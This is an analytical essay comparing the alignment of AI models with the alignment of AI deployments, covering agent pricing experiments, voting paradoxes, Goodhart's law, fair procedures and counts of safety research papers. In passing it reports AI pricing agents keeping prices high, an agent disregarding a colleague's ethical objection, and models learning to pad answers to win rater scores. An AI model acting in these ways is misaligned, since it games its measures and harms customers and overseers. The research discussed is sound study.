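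A longer draft, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues' *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), is more careful about the role of alignment. It classifies overloaded agencies as a risk that persists however well developers align their models. Alignment methods cause other risks, such as public debate becoming more uniform because many people use models trained towards similar, uncontroversial answers. Better alignment could reduce some problems, for example by making a model's stated reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reached a decision.

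### AI and the topics scientists study

Large-scale evidence from real use is harder to obtain. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026, *Nature*) examined 41.3 million research papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those whose authors had used AI tools. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

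Hao and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between what helps individual scientists and what helps science as a whole. AI works best on topics with plentiful data, so scientists who want to publish more may move to those topics and leave others unexplored.

The scientists chose whether to use AI, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Well-funded laboratories that already published a lot may have adopted it first. These choices could also explain why papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics. Suppose 30 of 100 biologists already study proteins, where data are plentiful, and only those 30 adopt AI. Papers that use AI will then cover a narrow range, although nobody has changed topic. If 20 more biologists switch from studying soil fungi to studying proteins with AI, science has become narrower. Comparing the papers that use AI with the rest can't distinguish these two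 cases.

Following the same scientists over time helps, but scientists choose when to start using AI. A laboratory may adopt it in the year it wins a large grant, which would increase its output anyway. Researchers could measure the effect on individual output by giving AI tools to randomly chosen laboratories. To measure the effect on the range of topics, they would need to randomize many whole fields. It's also unclear how much a 4.63% narrowing matters, since some of the topics that attract more scientists may deserve the attention.

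### Does alignment compose?

Großmann cites Shen and colleagues' experiment to support his claim that alignment does not compose, meaning that a system can be misaligned even if each of its parts is aligned. Similarly, ten drivers who each take the quickest road can together make it the slowest.

He argues that if people test one model's alignment to justify deploying thousands of copies, that alignment has to persist when the copies interact. If the group needs separate tests, the first tests didn't guarantee its safety. The same problem arises when the group interacts with customers, institutions and other groups, so developers can't solve it by aligning groups instead of models. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from safety engineering, where more reliable parts don't guarantee a safer system.

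Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies also use "aligned" to mean different things. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, call an agent aligned if it follows its own default opinion, and find that pressure to conform can push a whole population towards the opposite opinion. That is a real group effect, but the default opinion may not have been a good one.

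The kettle agents do what their owners want, both separately and as a pair. They don't keep prices low for customers, but nobody gave them that goal. The fishing agents fail at something they were trying to do. Shen and colleagues come closest to a direct test of Großmann's claim, because they judged lone agents and teams by the same principles. Even in their experiment, an agent that ignores a colleague's ethical objection may itself be misaligned.

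The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim, that good behaviour in one agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group, but this is still enough to justify testing groups. Designing systems to protect people doesn't remove the problem either, since Waymo's cars blocked the streets by being cautious about other people's safety.

### Simple markets, considerate agents and competition law

The pricing experiments are simple and sensitive to wording. Two firms with identical costs can keep prices high more easily than dozens of different firms could. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high despite random noise, differences in demand and different pricing algorithms, but real markets also have new competitors, and an extra seller brought prices down in Garra's experiment. Fish and colleagues also cite a study by Adams and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased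 their markups faster, but those firms may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Because the results are sensitive to the prompt's wording, a different prompt might prevent the harm. But a shop owner could also raise prices with an innocent sentence about profitability that a regulator would find nothing wrong with.

Developers could also train agents to consider people other than their owners. An agent that gave enough weight to customers' savings would charge $30 for a kettle, and only one shop would need such an agent. The other shop's agent would soon match the price, because it would then earn $600 a day instead of $200. But both owners would earn $400 a day less, and the owner of the considerate agent could recover the money by buying a different agent. This training would work better if every developer did it, or if the law required it.

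Governments already have laws about group outcomes. Competition law in the United States and Europe bans agreements to fix prices, and using software to carry out such an agreement is no defence. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report. But it is generally legal for a shop to watch and match its rival's prices, so prosecutors would struggle to prove an agreement between owners who have never met. Competition authorities have more power over the structure of a market. They can block a merger that would leave only two kettle shops, and don't need to prove that anyone agreed on a price.

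## Why societal goals are harder to specify than norms for a model

In the pricing experiments, economists could calculate the competitive price and measure how far above it the agents set their prices. Few societal goals have a benchmark like that. People who want a fair welfare system or a healthy political debate first have to agree on what "fair" or "healthy" means, and often they can't.

### Wicked problems

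*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) called the problems of social policy "wicked", meaning that the methods that work on "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or a chess puzzle, fail on them. Four of the properties of wicked problems it described matter most for AI. An example is a job centre (a public office that pays unemployment benefit and helps people find work) whose managers want to use AI to reduce long-term unemployment.

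Nobody can describe the problem of unemployment in a way that everyone accepts, and once a job centre's managers agree on a description, they have more or less chosen the solution. If people are out of work because they write poor applications, the centre needs a writing assistant. If local employers ignore anyone over 55, it needs software that looks for age bias in hiring. If people can't take evening jobs because the last bus leaves at six, AI may not help at all.

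Societal goals also lack a stopping rule, a test for when a problem is solved, such as checkmate in chess. The job centre could always do a little more for one more person, so its managers stop when they run out of money, time or patience.

They also can't immediately test whether the AI worked. Suppose 300 people find jobs in the first six months. Some may be unemployed again a year later, and some may have taken jobs that would have gone to other local people. The consequences go on for years, with no date on which anyone can add them all up.

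Finally, the managers can't undo the effects of a trial. Rittel and Webber's example was a motorway, which a city can't build just to see how it works. If software wrongly marks a claimant as uncooperative, and she loses her benefit and then her flat, correcting the software won't get her flat back.

A norm for a model can be much closer to a tame problem. Suppose a developer wants the job centre's assistant never to reveal a claimant's address to a stranger. Testers can write 1,000 attempts to get an address and run them all in an hour. If 12 succeed, the developer can retrain the model, and the testers can find out the same day whether that helped, without harming any real claimant. They still can't prove that the model will never reveal an address, because a finite number of observations can't generally certify a property like this for unlimited inputs, according to a result by Agarwal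 that Großmann cites.

### Three departments and a vote

Rittel and Webber thought that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good. A government might hope to get around this by taking a vote. Suppose three departments have to choose one of these ways to use AI in job centres:

- **Staff tool:** AI suggests vacancies to caseworkers, who still interview every claimant.
- **Self-service:** claimants get advice from an AI system on their phones, and most interviews end.
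- **Screening:** AI predicts who will be unemployed for over a year, and caseworkers interview only those people.

The finance department prefers the cheapest option. The employment department wants to concentrate help on the people who need it most, and thinks those people would be the first to give up on a phone app. The justice department wants a human to hear each case and particularly dislikes scoring people.

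| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Self-service | Screening | Staff tool |
| Employment | Screening | Staff tool | Self-service |
| Justice | Staff tool | Self-service | Screening |

Finance and justice prefer self-service to screening, finance and employment prefer screening to the staff tool, and employment and justice prefer the staff tool to self-service. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each department's ranking is consistent.

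The government could vote on two of the options and then put the winner against the third. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result.

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a cleverer rule could avoid them. He considered rules that take any possible rankings of three or more options and turn them into one complete and consistent ranking for the group. He then set three conditions:

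1. If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
2. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
3. No single member dictates the result.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all three. Rules other than dictatorship can produce a consistent ranking, although Korinek and Balwit's loose description of the theorem suggests otherwise. These rules break one of the other conditions. Suppose, for example, that each department gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. All three options score three points. If finance then changes its mind and ranks the staff tool above screening, the staff tool rises to four points and overtakes self-service, which still has three. No department has changed its preference between those two, so the points rule breaks the second condition.

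Groups can sometimes reach a sensible decision despite Arrow's theorem. If the employment department had ranked the staff tool above screening, the staff tool would have beaten both other options and there would have been no cycle. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. A rule that counted how strongly each department felt could avoid the theorem's result, but somebody would have to compare how strongly the finance department wants to save money with how strongly the justice department objects to scoring people.

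### A welfare function for a whole society

Korinek and Balwit begin with an ideal case without these difficulties. They assume that society has a complete ranking of all the relevant choices and builds, runs and controls the AI system itself. Social alignment would then be the same as direct alignment, with society as the operator.

Economists can write such a ranking as a social welfare function, which gives each possible outcome a score W. With u₁ to uₙ for the well-being of each of n people, two common versions are:

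utilitarian: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Rawlsian: W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

The second, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worst-off person. Suppose screening would leave three claimants with well-being scores of 9, 8 and 1, while the staff tool would leave each of them at 5. The totals are 18 and 15, so a utilitarian would choose screening. A Rawlsian would compare the lowest scores, 1 and 5, and choose the staff tool. These calculations make the disagreement precise but don't determine which rule to use.

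Functions like these appeal to AI developers, who already train systems to maximise a number. Korinek and Balwit warn that the usual versions count only results and may leave out duties and rights, such as a claimant's right to a hearing. They also consider a perfectly altruistic operator who tries to do what society wishes. If the operator misjudges those wishes, or those wishes change, the operator becomes a dictator, especially when no democratic process can correct the mistake.

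They consider the ideal unattainable because people disagree and no general method turns their disagreements into a complete and consistent ranking. They fall back on a partial ordering, which ranks only the choices on which society generally agrees. An AI system is socially aligned as long as it never contradicts one of those rankings. All three departments would presumably prefer any of their options to a system that sold claimants' medical details to employers, so the partial ordering rules out that system. It doesn't help the departments choose among their three options, because they don't agree unanimously on how to rank any two of them.

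To get more guidance, Korinek and Balwit suggest requiring near-universal rather than unanimous agreement. But if two thirds were enough, every pair of options in the example would have a winner, and the cycle would return. Ruling out cycles requires a majority above two thirds when there are three options, and above nine tenths when there are ten. In a ten-option cycle under that rule, fewer than a tenth of the people would reject each step, so at least one person would accept all ten steps and have a circular ranking of their own. A standard strict enough to avoid contradictions will therefore often be too strict to answer most of a government's questions.

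Korinek and Balwit see rights as a common way to write down a partial ordering. A right to a human interview would rule out self-service and screening but allow the staff tool. This works only if people agree on the right, and the finance department might not. Larger groups also tend to agree on less. Korinek and Balwit expect nearly all of humanity to agree on only a few points, one of which is that people should stay involved in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons. Anthropic and the US defence department said nearly the same thing about such weapons and still went to court, because they disagreed about who could change the terms.

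### Gaps in the contract and pressure on the numbers

Suppose the departments settle on screening after all. They still have to write a contract for the supplier, and it will be what economists call an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every case because nobody can foresee them all. For example, the contract may require an interview within a week for everyone the software rates as high-risk. If a factory closes and 2,000 people claim benefits in the same week, the contract doesn't specify who should be interviewed first.

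Companies and governments manage with incomplete contracts all the time. When an agreement has a gap, people fall back on social norms, economic incentives and legal principles, as Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) point out in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*. In the factory case, the supplier could telephone the department. But if the software has already sent out 300 appointments by the time anyone notices the problem, the call comes too late for some of the people who should have gone first.

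The department may prefer to give the supplier a numerical target. The usual objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop reflecting a goal once people are under pressure to improve the measure. For example, the share of claimants who find work within 13 weeks may be a good guide to how well a job centre is doing until the department ties the supplier's fee to it. The supplier then adjusts the software to favour people who would have found a job in week 14 anyway, because they need only a little help to meet the deadline. The share goes up, but a man who has been out of work for six years never gets an interview.

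Goodhart's law is a warning that allows for exceptions. Großmann cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that improving a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. The department could also do better by measuring several things, or by checking on some people a year later without telling the supplier which people it will check. Legislators have the same difficulty with social media, where companies can satisfy a vague duty by writing a long report, and can meet a fixed target without achieving its purpose.

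### Deployment can change what people want

Even a well-chosen goal may change. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system influences the preferences and values by which people later judge it. He suggests, for instance, that people who deal with AI systems every day may gradually come to accept them acting on their own.

Suppose the government chooses self-service, and the share of claimants satisfied with it rises from 40% in the first year to 70% five years later. The system may have improved, but many of the claimants may never have met a caseworker and so have nothing to compare it with, and those who hated the app may have stopped claiming. The government could keep interviews in some randomly chosen towns and compare opinions there. This would show whether the app had changed people's views, but not whether the government should follow the views people held before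 the change or the ones they hold now.

There is some evidence that AI systems can have such effects. In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching on X's ranking algorithm moved some users' political opinions to the right, and switching it off didn't move anyone's opinions back. Voters who decide how to regulate feeds may have formed some of their opinions on those feeds. But the experiment measured opinions about prosecutions and Ukraine, not about feeds, so Großmann's stronger claim still rests mostly on argument.

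A deployment can also change the data people use to evaluate it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of software that tells police where to patrol. The aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe all crime, so the software learns from arrests. Arrests depend on where the police have been. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one gets 60% of the patrols and therefore 60% of the arrests. Software trained on those arrests will recommend sending 60% of the patrols to that district again, and the next year's arrests will seem to confirm the recommendation.

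### People disagree about model norms too

Model alignment looked easy in the address example because nobody defends giving a claimant's address to a stranger, but developers also have to choose norms that are much harder to agree on. Großmann describes how Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove bias from a program that had learned associations between words by removing the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keeping the one between "queen" and "female". Most people would probably agree with both decisions, but somebody had to judge which links were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

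Stanczak and colleagues apply the theory of incomplete contracts to models themselves, treating the reward a developer gives a model during training as a contract. They note that an instruction such as "no harmful bias" is incomplete because the meanings of "harmful" and "bias" depend on context. Goodhart's law also applies to models. If raters tend to score longer answers higher, a model may learn to write longer answers that are no more helpful.

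Even the voting problem has a counterpart in training. Großmann cites work by Ge and colleagues showing that standard methods for combining many people's preferences into one reward can violate basic consistency conditions. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three ways of choosing a model's norms: asking a crowd, training on human feedback, and writing a constitution. They argue that on questions where reasonable people disagree morally, none of these gives enough reason to think the model's answer is right, or enough political legitimacy to impose it.

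Some requirements for deployments, however, are easy to specify. California's rule that robotaxi companies must answer emergency calls within 30 seconds is easier to test than almost any norm about bias, because anyone with access to the hotline can call it and time the response.

The difference is partly a matter of degree and depends on the norm and goal being compared, but two differences usually remain. First, developers can test much of a model's behaviour before anybody relies on it, while many effects of a deployment appear only after people have lived with it for months. Second, someone who dislikes one chatbot's norms can often use another, whereas an unemployed person usually has only one job centre. The second difference shrinks if a few models come to dominate the market or if an employer chooses the chatbot.

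### Shared public values

Disagreement may also be narrower than these arguments suggest. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John P. Nelson argues that every society already has near-consensus beliefs to build on. He takes the idea from the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, who calls these beliefs public values. They cover the rights and benefits citizens should have, the obligations they owe each other and the state, and the principles on which governments should base their policies.

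In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90% supported free speech, religious freedom, equality between men and women, equal civil rights, and physical liberty and safety. Over 80% supported protecting minority interests, access to health care, economic opportunity and privacy. These are large majorities for a country that Nelson describes as profoundly polarised.

Agreement like this can lead to laws. Nelson mentions the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, in which Congress prohibited spreading sexually explicit images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Public values also help when preferences change. Nelson expects people's opinions of a new technology to change quickly as they learn about it, but the values behind those opinions to change slowly. A government could therefore ask whether self-service had improved economic opportunity or damaged privacy,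 as well as whether claimants had got used to it.

But people can support two values without agreeing on what to do when they conflict. Screening might improve economic opportunity for people at risk of long-term unemployment, but it might require their medical and family records. A survey in which over 80% of people support both opportunity and privacy doesn't show how much of one they would give up for the other. Nelson acknowledges that people disagree about what these values mean in particular contexts, and gives fairness as an example of something everyone supports in the abstract. Amsterdam's officials had to choose among fairness measures because an imperfect model couldn't satisfy them all at once.

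Nelson proposes more deliberation, in which citizens learn about a technology, discuss it with each other and take time to work out their priorities. This may uncover agreement that an opinion poll would miss. But it may only give the finance and justice departments a clearer idea of why they disagree.

### A fair procedure instead of agreed values

Philosophers have instead suggested looking for agreement on how to decide. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI, which people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, build on this by arguing that AI systems should follow principles that result from a fair process. They object to just telling a model to be helpful, honest and harmless,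 because this gives too little guidance and doesn't justify the system to the people it affects.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a similar view and extends it beyond the model. It holds that successful alignment depends on people, institutions and technology working well together, so a fair process could set rules for job centres as well as for chatbots.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested one such process in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. The veil of ignorance is Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. Participants who didn't know their own position more often chose principles that would have an AI system prioritize the worst-off, and more often stood by that choice on reflection. The researchers attribute this to greater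 concern for fairness rather than to politics or attitudes to risk.

In the job centre example, officials who might turn out to be the claimant with a score of 1 would have good reason to choose the staff tool. An agreed procedure can also end a voting cycle, and the losing departments may accept the result because they accepted the rules beforehand. This is an advantage over waiting for everyone to share the same values, which may never happen.

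Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. The experiments lend his objection some support, because people behind the veil chose differently from people who knew their position. The choice of procedure therefore partly determined the outcome, as the order of voting did for the three departments. Defining a fair process may still be the easier problem, since most people will find it easier to agree that nobody should rig the vote than to agree on how to use AI in a job centre.

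LaCroix raises a more practical objection. Even if a panel used an entirely fair process to choose screening, the supplier could still build software that relied on a bad proxy and was too opaque for the panel to notice this. He also doubts that any real institution can be completely fair, because some participants always have more power, expertise and information than others.

### Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost

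LaCroix prefers to ask whether an AI system is "aligned enough", for whom, and with what downsides, rather than whether it is aligned. He says misalignment can have three sources: the objective may be a poor proxy, the people in charge may not know what the system is doing, or the system may benefit some people and harm others. Fixing one doesn't fix the rest, and can make them worse. For instance, giving more groups a say in the job centre's software may make it harder to write down a single objective for it.

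His questions make the dispute between the departments more concrete. Suppose a job centre has 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 will be out of work for over a year. The screening software picks 200 people for interviews, including 80 of those 100. The finance department pays for 200 interviews instead of 1,000 and may well think this is aligned enough. The people who lose out are the 20 the software missed, who would each have seen a caseworker under the staff tool.

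LaCroix also claims that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle, because anyone with a reliable measure could use it as a better objective. This seems too strong. The job centre can count the people it missed after a year, even though the software couldn't have used that number when it made its predictions. Amsterdam also counted its wrongful flags, though its own staff decided which ones were wrong. But nobody can measure how many missed people are too many, because that depends on how much the interviews matter compared with what else the government could buy with the money.

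He expects all of this to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more places and affect more kinds of people, though he presents this as a claim about the structure of the problem, not a theorem. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, whose developers could define its narrow goal precisely. A government could take this as a reason to start with something small, such as a tool that only suggests vacancies, but someone would still have to decide when it is good enough. In the example, only the three departments had a vote, and not the claimants.

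## How much work each task has received, and why

A model's behaviour is usually easier to test than a deployment's effect on society, so we might expect most researchers to work on models. Whether they do depends on what counts as work on deployment, which people who count research papers have defined differently.

### What the counts show

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems such as language models that produce text or images). The papers came from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and six American universities, and appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. A language model classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Within this research, the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release.

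To find work on high-stakes uses, Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of the generative AI papers for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and a few other topics. After dividing the credit for papers with authors at several institutions, they counted 67 such papers from the companies (4% of all their generative AI papers) and 217 from the universities (6%). Only 6 corporate and 16 academic papers dealt with behavioural risks such as persuasion, and none of those examined addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

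In a larger count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences based on their titles and abstracts. "Safety" meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and "ethics" meant harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. The models also labelled the kinds of method and evidence in each paper, and a paper could have several.

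| Method or evidence | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on the model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

The last row amounts to about 17 safety papers and 203 ethics papers in six years. Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research addresses harm to Black people and found that none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named a Black community. About 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to any people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts.

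Smaller reviews show the same pattern. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, started with 37,260 abstracts on language technology, filtered them by keyword and topic, and had three people read the remaining 790. They kept 281 papers about making AI behave in socially desirable ways. The largest group, 75 papers, was about learning people's preferences and optimising models to satisfy them. "Underspecified" was the label the readers used most often for the behaviour a paper was trying to achieve.

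Even these papers mostly concern model alignment. Dönmez and Falenska define their subject as the social desirability of AI behaviour, which would usually exclude studies of who should run a model or what its supplier's contract should reward.

*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) reviews 112 papers on AI agents for social good. Of these, 46 were purely conceptual, 33 used only simulations, 23 reported a small real-world test, and 5 reported a field deployment. The review acknowledges that testing an unready system on vulnerable people could hurt them, but criticizes papers that claim to benefit a community when they have only a prototype.

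### How far to trust the numbers

A language model that reads only an abstract will make mistakes, so Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat part of the work. The two agreed least about whether safety or ethics was important enough to a paper for it to count at all. They gave the same answer for 85% of papers, which sounds good, but both kept most papers, so they would often have agreed by luck. Researchers correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

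kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That implies the models would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, and they beat that by only 13 of a possible 28 percentage points. One of the researchers then reviewed 34 of these disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. The totals of 2,182 and 4,226 are therefore somewhat uncertain. This kind of error is much too small to explain the gap between 93.8% and 0.8%, although some papers may use data from a deployed system without mentioning it in the abstract.

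The definitions affect these counts more than the mistakes do. Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched many of the same conferences for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* and found almost equal numbers, with 2,959 papers on ethics alone, 2,874 on safety alone and 609 on both. Much of the difference comes from Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety, which includes making ordinary models robust and explaining their decisions. Silva and Oduro put those topics in a separate class.

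Strauss and colleagues' keywords also miss a great deal. The list includes medical words such as "hospital" and "clinician" and commercial words such as "hiring" and "marketing", but none for welfare, policing or traffic. A study of Amsterdam's Smart Check would count only if its abstract used another word on the list, such as "audit". Yet a paper that tests a new model on financial reports counts as high-stakes work even if nobody ever uses the model.

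Studying AI after deployment is also different from studying societal goals. Engineers who measure how often a hospital's chatbot crashes are studying a deployed system, but not whether patients get fair treatment. The experiments on pricing agents by Fish and colleagues address a societal goal, fair prices, but used a simulated market, so they wouldn't count as evidence from a deployed system. A change in the 0.8% therefore wouldn't show whether researchers had learned more about societal goals.

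These studies also count papers rather than money or staff. One paper may take two students a month, while another takes a large team two years and requires an agreement with a government agency. If studies of deployment are slower and more expensive, a count of papers will understate the effort that goes into them.

### Where deployment has received less work

Many of the 4,226 ethics papers are about models, so the total doesn't refute the claim that deployment is neglected. The largest group, with 1,778 papers, covers fairness and discrimination, which includes methods for making a model's errors more equal. Another 949 are about privacy, including ways to train a model without exposing anyone's data. Only 25 papers are mainly about AI in the public sector, and 140 are mainly about regulation and standards. Several of the larger groups also contain studies of real deployments, so the number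 of papers on deployment is higher than 25 but far lower than 4,226.

All of these counts miss much of the relevant work. They cover AI conferences, an archive of research on language technology, and papers on generative AI from eleven institutions, but leave out most of public administration, law, economics and the social study of technology. Much of the best evidence about the deployments in earlier sections came from outside AI conferences. Neprash and Barnett published their study of Medicare's AI reviews in a medical journal, and Kusano and colleagues published Waymo's crash record in a journal on traffic injuries. Planners were already writing about why social problems resist technical solutions in 1973.

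There is therefore good evidence that aligning deployment has received less work than aligning models in safety research at AI conferences and in what the leading AI companies publish. This is also true of ethics research at the same conferences if only papers that use evidence from a deployed system count as work on deployment, though ethics papers use such evidence six times as often as safety papers. Nobody has shown that it is true of research as a whole.

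One part of deployment, the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, seems to have received little attention from AI researchers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found 31 on improving human feedback and none specifically on these risks. They left out research on systems already in use and on the settings where AI operates, so their study can't show how much of that research the companies did. Companies have since taken up the topic of interacting systems, as Shen and colleagues' work on teams of agents shows, but Silva and Oduro found only 19 papers on it among their 2,182.

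Under the EU AI Act, developers of models face binding duties before many deployers do. The duties on general-purpose models have been enforceable since August 2026, while the EU postponed those for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. However, the Digital Services Act and California's robotaxi rules already bind deployers.

Companies' safety frameworks clearly give more attention to models than to deployment. In them, a developer promises to add safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Silva and Oduro write that the frameworks centre on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold for discrimination, for example in housing or employment. The two exceptions Silva and Oduro name are the chip company NVIDIA, whose framework refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and the developer Cohere.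 A developer may reply that landlords are responsible for how they use its model, but landlords have usually published no framework.

### Quick results

The simplest explanation for the imbalance is that researchers can measure a change to a model in hours. The table supports this, since nearly all safety papers use automated metrics. The choice of topics also supports it, because 72% of the safety papers are about interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), attacks on models or alignment training, and all three suit a researcher with a computer and an open model.

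Strauss and colleagues argue instead that concern about human extinction has drawn attention away from everyday harms. If that concern directly determined what people studied, we would expect many papers on its central fears. But Silva and Oduro counted only 28 papers, 1.3% of the total, on controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined. Ease of measurement explains the pattern of topics better, though concern about extinction may still have influenced the field. Some people work on interpretability because they fear extinction, and companies often publish such research outside conferences.

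Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain everything, because companies also stop reporting things they know how to measure. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports that developers released with 186 models and scored their detail from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and energy use. Reporting on environmental impact fell considerably after the third quarter of 2023, although energy use hadn't become harder to measure. One developer told the researchers that the environment was now a "touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad.

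Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. Interviewees said that such content was easier to measure than other social effects, and that offensive output embarrasses a company. Both explanations are plausible, but ten interviews can't show which matters more.

Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on society as a whole, such as inequality, because these depend on how people deploy a model. That was reasonable for a study of models, but if everyone who studies models does the same, other researchers have to study what happens after deployment.

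### Who holds the data

Outsiders who want to study a deployment often can't get the records. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100. It was 58 the year before, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the researchers had changed the questions and added companies. How people use the models and how that use affects the economy were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, which suggests that many others could disclose more if they chose to.

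Government agencies can be just as reluctant, as EFF's lawsuit for records of Medicare's pilot shows.

Researchers have found ways around this, such as the browser extensions that record people's feeds and Lighthouse's arrangement with Amsterdam. But these depend on volunteers to install the extensions and on a city willing to cooperate.

Poor access to data may explain what academics leave undone, but it can't explain why companies publish so little about high-stakes uses. Companies have the data that academics lack, so if data were the main obstacle, they should devote a larger share of their papers to these uses than universities do. In Strauss and colleagues' count, they devote a smaller share, 4% against 6%. The gap is wider for some topics. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8, although universities produced only a little over twice as many papers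 overall.

### What companies gain

Research on a model can improve the product. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers first used reinforcement learning from human feedback for safety, then found it also made models more helpful. But a study showing that a popular chatbot makes some users dependent on it would reduce sales, and might help somebody sue the company. A developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

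Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an outsider who writes a whole paper about bias will naturally describe the method in detail, while a developer's report on a new model has to cover many subjects. The fall in reporting by the same companies over time is better evidence that incentives matter.

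Whatever their incentives, companies do publish research on safety in general. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. Companies also record prompts, errors and how long people stay, because they need this information to run a service, but they rarely publish it. A count of papers therefore measures what the public can learn from companies, which may be much less than the companies know.

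Companies sometimes benefit from publishing. Waymo's employees study its crashes in detail, and good results help it persuade regulators and passengers. The company was less forthcoming about how many of its cars stopped during the power cut. So the commercial explanation is most useful for predicting which facts a company will release.

### Shared responsibility and late effects

A model's developer is usually clearly responsible for aligning it, since the developer trains the model and can change it. In San Francisco's power cut, none of the organisations involved was responsible for how the whole city would cope. Organisations have no clear reason to pay for research on an outcome that none of them is responsible for.

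Governments often have this problem in their own use of AI. *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, a guide for governments from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls their adoption of AI "often piecemeal". It also quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, on the "surprising lack of evidence" about whether AI tools work.

A clear owner helps but may not be enough, because the owner also needs a reason to publish bad news. Amsterdam's city government owned Smart Check from start to finish and produced one of the best-documented tests of any welfare algorithm. Medicare's agency just as clearly owns the WISeR pilot, but members of Congress complained that it hadn't released comprehensive data.

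Timing makes deployments harder still, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, a government can easily change how it uses a technology but doesn't know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are visible, people have adapted to the technology, budgets have been built around it, and changing how it is used is expensive. The OECD similarly urges governments to act on early signs, before trends become "expensive and difficult to shift".

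Suppose a government replaces its job-centre interviews with an app. In the first month, it could bring the interviews back by moving some appointments, but it has little evidence that it should. Three years later, it has good data showing that older claimants do worse, but the interviews are much harder to bring back because it has closed 200 offices and the caseworkers have other jobs.

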